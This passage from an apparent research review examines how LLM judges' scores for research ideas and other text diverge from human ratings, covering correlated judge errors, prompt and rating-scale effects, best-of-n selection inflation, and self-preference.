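Claude Opus gave higher scores than people did on every criterion. GPT-5.1 gave much higher scores for how clear and orderly the explanations were, but slightly lower scores for accuracy. The pattern held for a second network, where GPT-5.1 scored comprehensibility 0.62 points higher than people did and faithfulness 0.03 points lower.

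The small negative gaps depend on who is in the human panel. Beginners gave the first system an average of 4.17 and experts 3.76, and GPT-5.1 scored both faithfulness and correctness higher than the experts did. The raters agreed poorly, with an average single-rater ICC of 0.07, so a gap of a tenth of a point means little. The difference between the judges is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the human scores. Claude Opus scored faithfulness 0.80 points higher than GPT-5.1 did, but comprehensibility 0.31 points lower.

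In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026), GPT-5-mini gave slightly lower scores than people did overall. The model wrote 30 reports explaining statistics on racial disparities in California sentencing. Both the model and people with university training in statistics then scored them from 0 to 1. The model's average was 0.71 and the human average was 0.76, even though the model was judging its own writing and self-preference should have raised its scores. It scored the reports' treatment of data limitations 0.19 lower than people did, and their treatment of p-values 0.05 higher.

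These differences make it unsafe to call a whole model family lenient. Gemini looks lenient in several studies, but Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another. Claude was more generous than both GPT-5.1 and the human raters in the study by Chouman and colleagues, but it was the strictest of three models that judged the psychological safety of 3,000 chatbot replies in *aipsy-judge* (2026). Gemini was the most lenient there, with an average score of 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT-5 and 3.67 for Claude. In replies to users in crisis, Gemini flagged failures 9.7% of the time and Claude 30.8%. The study had no human scores, so Gemini may have missed failures or Claude may have flagged too many.

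### Why agreement among judges does not prove them right

When several LLM judges give an idea similar scores, it is tempting to treat their average as close to the truth. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between judges. Suppose that each of *k* judges scores every idea δ points too high and also makes an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) of their average is

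$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

If δ and σ are both 1 point, the RMSE is 1.41 with one judge and 1.05 with ten. Adding more judges can't bring it below 1. The standard error calculated from the judges' disagreement falls from 1 to 0.32, so the panel looks about three times as precise even though its RMSE has fallen by only about a quarter.

Asking one judge repeatedly has the same limitation. In Sunkavalli's audit, every judge reached a common reliability threshold (0.80) with one or two scores per essay, but further repeats did not move the averages closer to the human scores.

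Real judges' random errors aren't independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives an effective number of independent judges of

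$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. Even when all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

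Judges from different model families can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges comparing chatbot answers provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds. Treating every judge's vote as separate evidence therefore makes results look more certain than they are. In simulated samples of 100 pairs of answers, it produced a statistically significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that errors were not independent across model families when the judges shared a prompt.

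If ten judges scoring research ideas were also equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, the RMSE in the example would be 1.13 instead of 1.05. The judges in these studies chose labels or answers rather than giving ratings, so the exact figure may differ for ratings. The effective number of judges also doesn't measure an offset that all the judges share.

In the hate speech ratings, the judges agreed with each other on something that people see differently. The nine LLMs' agreement on whether a comment was hate speech was 0.86 (Krippendorff's alpha), compared with 0.66 among people. This was the LLMs' second-highest agreement across the ten questions, but their average agreement with the median human answer was lowest on this question.

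*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested whether LLM judges share a bias with LLMs' descriptions of themselves. The 25 models answered questionnaires about their own behaviour, and people and a panel of three LLM judges rated samples of the models' writing. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference remained after controlling for the samples' length and formatting.

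If a single common factor explained the judges' scores, the self-descriptions and the human ratings, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations. That product is about 0.3, given a correlation of 0.59 between judges and people, but the observed correlation was only 0.18. This suggests the judges and the self-descriptions share something that human ratings lack. But with only 25 models, the shortfall could be chance, and the pattern appeared on just one of five traits. The finding also concerns which models the judges rated higher, not whether their scores were too high overall. If the shared component is real, checking whether the judges agree with one another would not reveal it, because they could all have it.

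## Does the gap survive other instructions and rating scales?

An LLM judge's instructions can change how strict it is and which of two ideas it prefers. The effect is usually small on tasks with fairly clear standards, such as rating the tone of a sentence. But when one LLM judged the novelty of research ideas, a short rewording of its instructions changed more than half of its verdicts. A gap measured with a single prompt may therefore be specific to that judge and prompt, and another prompt might shrink or reverse it.

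### What changing the instructions can show

Swapping the judge while keeping the prompt fixed tests whether a gap belongs to one model. The complementary test keeps the judge and the ideas fixed and changes the instructions, such as the rubric's wording, the rating scale, the examples or the strictness requested. If judge *J* scores idea *i* from method *m* with prompt *p* and again with prompt *p′*, the score equation gives

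$$X_{iJp}-X_{iJp'} = (b_{Jp}-b_{Jp'}) + (g_{Jmp}-g_{Jmp'}) + \text{noise}$$

The human scores cancel out when a study compares two prompts, as they do when it compares two judges. The study needs them only to show which prompt brings the judge closer to people.

A prompt can move the average score without improving the ranking. In the earlier five-idea example, an instruction that took two points off every score would make Judge A's scores match the human reviewers' exactly. Judge C would still rank the ideas as poorly as before, and its average gap would be −2. Researchers who compare prompts should therefore report both the signed gap and a measure of ranking.

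### Novelty verdicts under different prompts

The most thorough test on research ideas is *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026). The researchers selected 154 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and 145 whose originality most had disputed and none had praised. Papers in the first group were rated in the top tenth of their research area, and those in the second group in the bottom tenth. The judges saw only the abstracts, with the experimental results removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another 154 ideas, each from only the name of a research area.

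Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each LLM idea was less novel than the praised paper it was paired with. To check this, they had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs without knowing the source of each idea. The professor chose the human idea as more novel every time, although Claude Opus 4.6, one of the study's judges, had got 25 of those pairs wrong.

Six judges, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, assessed the ideas both singly and in pairs. The researchers started from a reference setup and changed one feature at a time. In the reference prompt, they defined novelty and warned against crediting haphazard combinations of known methods. In another prompt, they told the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. In a third, they asked only which idea is novel.

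The table shows how GPT-5.4 judged the 154 pairs that contained an LLM idea. The percentages follow from two published accuracy figures, one counting ties as wrong and the other counting them as half right.

| Prompt | Human idea wins | Tie | LLM idea wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 78% | 5% | 17% |
| "Reviewers found one of these novel" | 94% | 3% | 4% |
| "Which is novel?" | 41% | 10% | 49% |

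Counting ties as wrong, accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower without the mention of reviewers than with it. The verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. This instability doesn't depend on the assumption about the LLM ideas, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

The judge compared the ideas in pairs, so a change in general leniency cannot explain the result. The prompt must have changed how the judge treated LLM ideas relative to human ones, which is the *g* term in the equation. The same model could look strongly biased toward LLM ideas or free of that bias, depending on a sentence in its instructions.

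That sentence was false for these pairs, though, because no reviewer had seen the LLM ideas, and it may have led the judge to look for the idea that most resembled a conference paper. Differences in writing style probably aren't the main cause. When Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short research plan in the same format, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 90% with the reviewer prompt and 22% with the bare question, an even larger difference.

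The effect was much smaller when both ideas came from people. On those pairs, the same prompt change moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. Testing only on human papers would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge, although it was the less steady of the two on LLM ideas.

Prompts also affected comparisons between two LLMs that generate ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea to its own in 38% of pairs with the reference prompt and 67% with the reviewer prompt. Ties count as losses for Opus, so the 38% doesn't show that Sonnet's ideas won more often. But the choice of prompt could change how large Opus's advantage appears in a paper that reports only one of these figures. Averaged over the judges, changing the prompt altered between a quarter and a third of such verdicts.

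More reasoning did not make the judges reliably better. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low usually made little difference. It lowered accuracy by at most 7 points and helped some judges. Supplying five abstracts of related work raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse with unlimited literature searches than Claude Opus 4.6 did with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much.

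Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which the abstracts had turned GPT-5.4's correct verdict into a wrong one, and these cases suggest why related work helped so little. In some, the judge found each component of an original idea in a different abstract and dismissed the whole as a simple combination. In others, it first identified an LLM idea as a mixture of known parts, then called it novel after finding that none of the five abstracts contained it. The prompt may have contributed to both errors, because it defined novelty relative to the supplied papers.

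### Strict with one procedure, lenient with another

The study reports accuracy rather than a signed gap, so its headline figures don't show whether a prompt made judges too generous or too harsh. For ideas judged one at a time, though, readers can work out the direction. The study gives separate F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel" verdicts, which, with the known number of ideas of each kind, determine how many original ideas a judge rejected and how many unoriginal ones it accepted.

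The next table shows the share of the 299 human ideas that each judge called novel. By the reviewers' labels, 52% were novel. The last two rows are for existing novelty-checking systems, which use their own instructions and run their own literature searches.

| Procedure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference prompt | 26% | 54% |
| Reference prompt, low reasoning effort | 33% | 45% |
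| Five related abstracts added | 33% | 54% |
| AI-Scientist's novelty check | 12% | 75% |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 86% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 was 25 percentage points stricter than the reviewers with the reference prompt and 34 points more lenient than them as part of the Idea Novelty Checker. Calling it a lenient or strict judge of novelty therefore makes little sense without saying how it was used. Compared with the reference prompt, AI-Scientist's procedure made GPT-5.4 stricter but Claude Opus 4.6 more lenient.

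These two systems change much more than the wording, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of instructions. A cleaner test deletes only the reference prompt's warnings about trivial novelty. Deleting them raised the average F1 on the human ideas by 10 points for GPT-5.4 and 7 points for GPT-5.2, but lowered it by about 6 points for GPT-5.1 and 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

A single change in leniency could produce both results. With the warnings in place, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 called only about a quarter of the ideas novel, so greater leniency would bring them closer to the reviewers' 52%. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 were already close to that figure, so the same change would make them call too many ideas novel. If this explanation is right, deleting the warnings mostly lowered the threshold for calling an idea novel and did not make any of the judges better at recognising originality.

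The warnings also affected human and LLM ideas differently. In pairwise judging, removing the warnings made little difference for most judges when both ideas came from people, but it made all six judges less accurate when one idea came from an LLM. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that LLM ideas more often string together known methods, which judges are warned not to reward. A rubric that penalises such combinations can therefore change the judge-human gap more for LLM ideas than for human ones.

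### Tasks with clearer standards

Instructions matter less when people largely agree about what the scores mean. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate how positive or toxic short sentences were. They tested each model with every combination of three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, or 120 judge designs per task. At least ten people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the judges' scores to that range.

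Averaged over the designs, the size of the judge-human gap was 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, or about 1% and 3% of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Llama-3.3-70B's estimated gap on the novelty of research ideas was about 20%. The human raters agreed more about sentiment (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86) than about toxicity (0.68), and the toxicity judges were also more sensitive to their instructions. Research ideas fit this pattern, since experts agree about them even less, only slightly more often than chance. But two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, and an LLM wrote the sentences to cover a range of scores, which may have made them easier to rate than ordinary text.

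More detailed prompts reduced the average size of the gap in toxicity scores, from 0.21 points with a minimal prompt to 0.12 with one that described every score and gave many examples. Agreement with individual human scores also rose slightly. Sentiment scores hardly changed. Each model had its own tendency to rate too high or too low, which was fairly consistent across the two tasks, so changing the prompt did not erase the differences between judges.

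In a third task, detailed prompts made the judges less lenient without changing their accuracy much. The same models checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions and were given the correct answers. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of their mistakes with the minimal prompt and 52% with the most detailed one. The judges were about 96.5% accurate on average, so a typical judge made about 21 mistakes. With the most detailed prompt, it would have accepted about 11 wrong answers instead of 17, but rejected about 10 right answers instead of 4.

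The detailed prompt changed almost only the judge's leniency. It balanced the two kinds of mistake, which removed the average gap, but the judge was still wrong about as often. The finding depends on a small number of difficult answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also treated the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the designs agreed, so an error shared by nearly all of them would not be counted as an error. Changing the reasoning effort had no detectable effect on accuracy or leniency.

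### Scales, labels and the order of the rubric

One of the larger effects came from how the scale was numbered. Scales from −3 to 3 and from 1 to 7 both have seven steps, but the judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points on the first, more than twice the average size of the gap on the second. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the judges treat zero as "neutral", so they may give it to a harmless sentence that should get −3, the lowest toxicity score. Switching scales moved one design's average by 0.93 points. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the choice of scale changed toxicity scores by only 0.07 points on average. Longer prompts that explained the scores also reduced the problem.

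The novelty and feasibility of research ideas, like toxicity, run from none to a lot, so a scale with zero in the middle can lead to the same misreading. A judge might give a 0 to an idea with no novelty, which would become a 4 after conversion to a seven-point scale.

Small changes to how the rubric is presented can change many of a judge's scores. Li and colleagues had five models score chatbot responses from 1 to 5, then varied the prompt. Listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the benchmark, and up to 46% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores.

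Most of these changes seem to have cancelled out, because the overall distribution of scores stayed much the same for every judge except Qwen3-8B. Reversing the rubric changed GPT-4o's scores by less than 0.3 points on average, counting increases and decreases alike, so its mean score also moved by less than 0.3 points. Its rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.58 on one benchmark and from 0.55 to 0.58 on another. Rubric order is therefore unlikely to cause a large gap between judge and human scores, but it adds enough noise to change which of two similar ideas scores higher.

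Examples have stronger effects. Adding a model answer labelled with the top score changed 45% to 46% of GPT-4o's scores and generally brought judges' scores closer to people's. Model answers labelled 1 to 4 moved several judges' scores toward the labelled score. Li and colleagues began the study after noticing that a single example of a 4-point response shifted a judge's scores for unrelated responses. Adding one mediocre proposal to a prompt as an illustration might therefore shift the scores of a whole batch of ideas.

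The length of the scale may matter too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six LLMs to score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They compared the students' average score for each item with the LLMs' average, using an intraclass correlation that counts a difference in leniency as disagreement.

| Scale | Agreement between people and LLMs | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
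|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

People and LLMs agreed most on the 0–5 scale, but only by a small margin. With 150 items, each agreement figure is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. The best scale also varied by task, with agreement highest on 0–10 for open-ended chatbot answers and on 0–100 for sentence similarity. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

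The people in this study also changed scales, so the weaker result on the 0–10 scale may not be due to the LLMs. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93. The LLMs also agreed less with the men than with the women on the 0–10 scale. Changing only the judge's scale and converting the results would avoid this problem, but the judge and the people would then have different instructions.

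The LLMs were least consistent across scales on the most subjective tasks. When Li, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's own scores on the three scales, agreement averaged about 0.94 or higher for sentence similarity, toxicity and moral choices, but only about 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers. Converting a judge's scores from one scale to another is therefore riskier for research ideas than for tasks with clear standards.

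### Asking for a stricter judge

The most direct way to reduce a positive gap is to ask the judge to be stricter. Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, where GPT-5.4 judged whether suggested improvements to commercial websites were useful. Three experts had labelled 43 of the suggestions. GPT-5.4 accepted 43% of those the experts had rejected, so the researchers added one sentence to its instructions encouraging conservative judgments. Agreement with the experts' majority verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

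The improvement is small, and so is the sample. If chance agreement was about 50%, a rise of 0.08 in kappa means roughly two more of the 43 verdicts matched the experts'. Kappa also doesn't measure how much of the original leniency remained. A later check with a newer model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59, so changing the judge may have helped more than changing the sentence. The task was also to judge the usefulness of website improvements, and the same sentence could affect judgments of novelty differently.

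Hiroaki Furukawa varied strictness much more systematically in a paper in the proceedings edited by Hayama (2025), *20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems*. GPT-5 evaluated 30 ideas on four criteria, each with seven strictness settings from −3 to +3, for 7⁴, or 2,401, possible combinations. The settings affected scores for novelty and specificity most and scores for workability, a criterion close to feasibility, least.

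One explanation is that a judge has more freedom to decide how original an idea must be to earn a high score than to decide whether it could work. Another is that the feasibility scores started near one end of the scale and had less room to move. In either case, even if asking the judge to be strict closes the gap on novelty, most of the gap on feasibility may remain, so researchers need to check each criterion separately.

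Furukawa also matched the settings to individual participants, and the matched settings came closer to people's ratings than the neutral setting did. The participants differed so widely that no single level of strictness could suit them all. One person's average ratings were about two points higher than another's on all four criteria.

A better match is less impressive if the settings are tested on the same ideas used to choose them. The neutral setting is one of the 2,401 combinations, so the best combination can never do worse than neutral on those ideas. With only 30 ideas, some combinations will fit a participant partly by luck. A convincing test would use one set of ideas to choose the settings and another to measure the match.

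Some instructions have little effect, such as when Bao and colleagues asked their judges to use the extreme scores. A judge may be able to lower all its scores when instructed but still not identify which ideas deserve the lowest ones.

### When a rewording removes the gap

Suppose a judge scores research ideas 1.5 points higher than experts do, and a reasonable rewording of its prompt removes the gap. Anyone using the first prompt still got the higher scores, but the gap came from the combination of judge and prompt. If the gap instead stays near 1.5 points under several reasonable prompts, it more likely comes from the judge itself or from an unusually strict group of experts.

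The conclusion depends on which rewordings count as reasonable. An instruction to subtract 1.5 points from every score would close the gap but wouldn't show what caused it. A reasonable rewording changes the words of the instruction but not the judgment it requests. One example is a rubric that another researcher might have written for the same purpose. Researchers should choose the rewordings before comparing the resulting scores with the human scores. Otherwise, they can keep trying prompts until one happens to produce the gap they expected, or no gap.

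Results from an instruction to be strict are harder to interpret because usually only the judge receives it. Experts given the same instruction might also lower their scores, which would bring the gap back. Testing whether the judge is more lenient than people therefore requires giving both the same instructions. An extra instruction for the judge is fine if the aim is only to get useful scores, provided they remain useful on new ideas.

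A strictness setting that closes the gap on one set of ideas may not close it on new ideas, even from the same source. If the gap for individual ideas has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average gap over 30 ideas has a standard error of about 0.27. A setting that brings the average gap to zero on those 30 ideas could therefore leave a gap of half a point on new ones from the same source.

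New ideas can cause a much larger error if they differ in quality from the ideas used to tune the instruction and the judge compresses the scale, as Judge B does in the five-idea example. A strictness instruction tuned on the two weakest ideas would lower Judge B's scores by about 2.1 points and leave the two strongest ideas more than two points too low. The test set therefore needs to include weak and strong ideas from every generation method that the judge will compare.

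## Does the gap depend on who or what produced the ideas?

It usually does. When the same LLM judge scores text from several sources, the judge-human gap tends to be larger for LLM-written text than for human-written text, and in one study the gap changes sign. Length and wording explain part of the difference, and how researchers choose which ideas to compare can explain another part.

### Comparing gaps between sources

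The third control changes where the ideas come from while keeping the judge, its instructions and the human raters fixed. Earlier sections changed the judge or its instructions and kept the ideas fixed.

Suppose a judge scores the ideas from a new multi-agent system 1.5 points higher than experts do. The researchers could have the same judge and experts score ideas from people, from a plain prompt to the same model, and from a plain prompt to another model, and repeat this with other task briefs. If the gap is about 1.5 points every time, the multi-agent system did not cause it. If the gap is 1.5 points for the system but 0.3 for a plain prompt to the same model, the judge overrates the system's ideas in particular. If the gap is large for every LLM source but absent for people's ideas, the judge probably favours LLM text in general.

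In terms of the score equation, the difference between the gaps for methods *A* and *B* is

$$\text{gap}_A-\text{gap}_B = (g_{JA}-g_{JB})-(g_{HA}-g_{HB}) + \text{noise}$$

Comparing the judge-human gap across sources cancels out the judge's general leniency and the panel's general strictness, so a strict panel cannot make the gaps unequal. A panel that prefers one source can make them unequal, and the story experts in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues may have had such a preference. The gaps can also differ if the judge compresses its scores into a narrow range and people rated one source's ideas higher, so the comparison should use ideas that people rated about equally.

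### Research questions from papers and from GPT-5.5

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* compares research questions behind published papers with questions from LLMs. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. The papers were all in the top tenth of their subfields by citations and had appeared at a conference or in a journal. LLMs extracted each paper's contributions and the gaps its authors saw in earlier work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions connecting the two. The reference questions therefore express human ideas in an LLM's wording. People checked 50 of them against the papers and accepted all 50.

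Six LLMs read the earlier work behind each reference question, and each model wrote five questions of its own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in the literature. A model won a comparison if its highest-scoring question scored higher than the reference question.

GPT-5.5 did best. On non-obviousness, it won with both judges in 27% of comparisons when the judges scored each question alone, and in 49% when they saw the reference and all five generated questions together. For 50 cases, two experts also compared the reference with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, on non-obviousness only and without knowing which was which.

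| Rater | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the reference | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

With 50 cases, the 95% interval around Expert 1's 78% runs from about 65% to 87%, so the preference is clear. The interval around Expert 2's 56% runs from 42% to 69%. Leaving out ties, Expert 2 chose the reference 28 times out of 47, which could easily be chance.

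The experts and the judges reached the same verdict in only 22% to 40% of cases, but chance alone would produce 19% to 36% agreement, given how often each rater chose each option. The experts and judges therefore differed mainly in which source they generally preferred, as one would expect from a judge-by-method interaction.

Self-preference doesn't easily explain Gemini's choices, because Gemini wrote the text of the reference questions but chose GPT-5.5's question ten times as often as the reference question.

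But the judges' percentages probably exaggerate their preference for GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat a single reference. If all six questions were equally good and a judge ranked them at random, one of GPT-5.5's would come first five times out of six (83%). If ties are possible, a judge that picked each score from 0 to 3 at random would record 68% wins for GPT-5.5, 25% ties and 7% losses. Gemini favoured GPT-5.5 somewhat more than this random scorer would, and DeepSeek favoured it less. The judges may have had little preference for a typical GPT-5.5 question.

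The experts compared two questions, so an expert with no preference would have chosen each about equally often. If they had shared the judges' standards, they should have tended to choose GPT-5.5's question, which was supposedly the best of its five. They tended to choose the reference question instead, so they did disagree with the judges. The judges may have missed what made the reference questions better, rather than having a particular bias toward GPT-5.5's.

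The reference questions came from successful papers, so they had also been selected. The result therefore does not show that experts would prefer an ordinary researcher's question to one from GPT-5.5. Experts may also have recognised some questions from well-known papers in their field, even though nobody told them the source.

In a second test, the researchers generated the questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-5.5 and removed restrictive instructions from the prompt. The experts still preferred the reference, in 62% and 56% of 50 cases, but the judges moved much closer to them. Gemini chose the generated question in 50% of cases, which was 20 percentage points more often than the average expert, down from 56 in the first test. DeepSeek chose it in 40% of cases, 10 points more often than the average expert, down from 26.

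Both the generating model and its prompt had changed, but results from the whole benchmark isolate the prompt's effect. With Gemini as both generator and judge, the new prompt cut the generated questions' win rate on non-obviousness from 70% to 52%. Both figures use the best of five questions, so that selection rule cannot explain the drop. The judge's verdicts therefore depended on the generator's instructions as well as the judge's own.

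The experts described many of the generated questions as narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. When the researchers asked the two judges about this directly, the judges found the reference question less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the original 50 cases. The researchers conclude that narrowness is closely related to what experts mean by non-obviousness, but the evidence for this is weak. The judges' verdicts on narrowness matched Expert 1's verdicts on non-obviousness in 72% and 76% of cases, but all three usually chose the reference question, so chance alone would give 66% and 71%. The judges matched Expert 2 slightly less often than chance would predict.

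### Choosing ideas by their scores

When a researcher picks the top-scoring item from a set, such as the best of five questions, its score tends to overstate its quality even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose five ideas all deserve exactly 5 points, and a judge scores them with no bias but with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the five scores will average 6.16, so a researcher who keeps the top-scoring idea and reports its score will overstate its quality by about 1.16 points on average.

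If people then rate the chosen idea, they will give it 5 on average, so the judge-human gap will average +1.16. A baseline method that produced only one idea would have an average gap of zero. The judge would therefore appear to favour the new method, although it scored every idea the same way.

The overstatement grows with the number of ideas, to 1.54 points for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of 100. It shrinks when the ideas really differ in quality, because the judge then chooses partly on merit. If true quality has a standard deviation of τ and the judge's error has a standard deviation of σ, the average overstatement for the top idea is

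$$c_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

where $c_n$ depends on the number of ideas and is 1.16 for five. If σ and τ are both 1 point, the top idea of five is really 0.82 points better than average, and the judge overrates it by another 0.82.

Much of GPT-5.5's lead in RQ-Bench could come from comparing the best of its five questions with a single reference. When Gemini scored each question alone for non-obviousness, GPT-5.5's best question averaged 1.98 and the reference 1.41, a lead of 0.57. The reference scores had a standard deviation of 0.87. If the scores for GPT-5.5's questions had the same average and spread, the best of five would lead by about 1.0. Five questions from one model about the same papers probably vary less than that, so picking the best may not explain the whole lead. But the result doesn't show that a typical GPT-5.5 question would outscore the reference.

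Asking the same judge to score the winner again does little to correct the overstatement, because LLM judges tend to repeat their scores, including the errors, as Tiwari's judges did. A second judge helps only as far as its errors differ from the first judge's. If their errors correlate at 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel of nine, the second judge will still overrate the best of five equally good ideas by about 0.45 points.

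A method tuned on a judge's scores benefits in the same way. Suppose developers try 20 equally good versions of a prompt, have a judge score hundreds of ideas from each, and keep the version with the highest average. Random errors on individual ideas mostly average out, but any extra points the judge gives for a version's style remain. If those extra points have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the versions, the judge will overrate the winner by about 0.56 points, an advantage that an untuned baseline doesn't get. Collecting more scores from the same judge won't reveal the problem.

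To avoid this, researchers can use one judge to develop the method and choose the ideas, then have people score those ideas. To find out how good a method's typical output is, they can compare ideas drawn at random from each method, with no selection by score.

### Does a judge prefer its own writing?

The gap changed sign in a study of feedback on programming exercises. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) used 90 student explanations of what a piece of code does. OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on each one, and nine teaching assistants wrote another 270 messages. Three of the researchers scored every message out of 10 without knowing who had written it, and o1 scored them with the same rubric.

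The researchers rated o1's feedback higher than the teaching assistants', with averages of 8.50 and about 7.9. But o1 scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did and the assistants' feedback lower, and both differences were statistically significant. Leniency alone can't explain this, because it would have raised the scores of both groups, and neither can a compressed scale, which would have brought the two averages closer together.

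The study can't show whether o1 preferred its own writing or LLM writing in general, because no other LLM wrote any feedback. Length could also have contributed, since o1's messages averaged 61 words and the assistants' about 35.

High scores for a judge's own model are not enough to show self-preference. The model may really write better answers, and the judge may be lenient with everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings to separate these explanations. In slightly simplified notation, they model judge *J*'s score for answer *i* on criterion *d* as

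$$X_{iJd} = \alpha+\delta_J+\beta_J H_{id}+\gamma_J\,\text{own}_{iJ}+\lambda_J\,\text{family}_{iJ}+\eta_d+e_{iJd}$$

*H* is the average human score for the answer. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it. δ is the judge's general leniency, η allows for differences between criteria, and β measures how steeply the judge's scores rise with people's, which allows for compression. After accounting for these, γ is the extra credit the judge gives its own answers, and λ is the extra credit it gives answers from other models in its family.

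For example, if β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge would score another model's answer at 0.40 and its own at 0.65, even though people scored both at 0.5.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the model to answers from nine LLMs to 596 prompts, which included open-ended questions and summarization tasks. Three trained annotators scored each of the 5,364 answers on six criteria, and the same nine LLMs served as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower than their quality warranted, especially on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

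The effects were small, about 0.02 points on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1.0. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also differed by about 0.02 points, so an effect of that size could change which model came first. Most judges showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries, though the summarization data were also older and some models may have trained on them. If the pattern extends to research ideas, which are even more open-ended, a check on summaries could understate self-preference.

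The method depends on accurate human scores. Suppose a judge scores every answer at its true quality, so it has no self-preference, but its own answers are one point better than the rest. If half of the variance in human scores among answers from the same source is noise, the regression estimates β at 0.5 instead of 1. It then attributes half of the one-point difference to quality and the other half to self-preference.

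Noise in the human scores is a real concern, because the annotators' Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28. However, all three annotators agreed exactly 81% of the time, and alpha was low partly because so many scores were near the top. Replacing the human scores with the average of several LLM judges from another family gave similar results, so noise is a less likely explanation. For research ideas, where human scores are also noisy, the regression would need several human ratings per idea or a further correction for noise.

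The regression also assumes that, apart from self-preference, people and judges have the same preferences, such as for long answers. If judges score a style higher than people do, and the judge's model writes in that style, the regression will count the extra credit as self-preference. The judge would still be biased toward its model, but also toward anyone else who wrote the same way.

### Length, detail and wording

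Some scorers favour LLM ideas they did not write. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) had three automatic systems score 4,813 unusual uses for a shoe or a fork. Of these, 3,548 came from ChatGPT-4o and the rest from 81 psychology students. Two trained people who did not know the sources scored all the answers for originality from 1 to 5.

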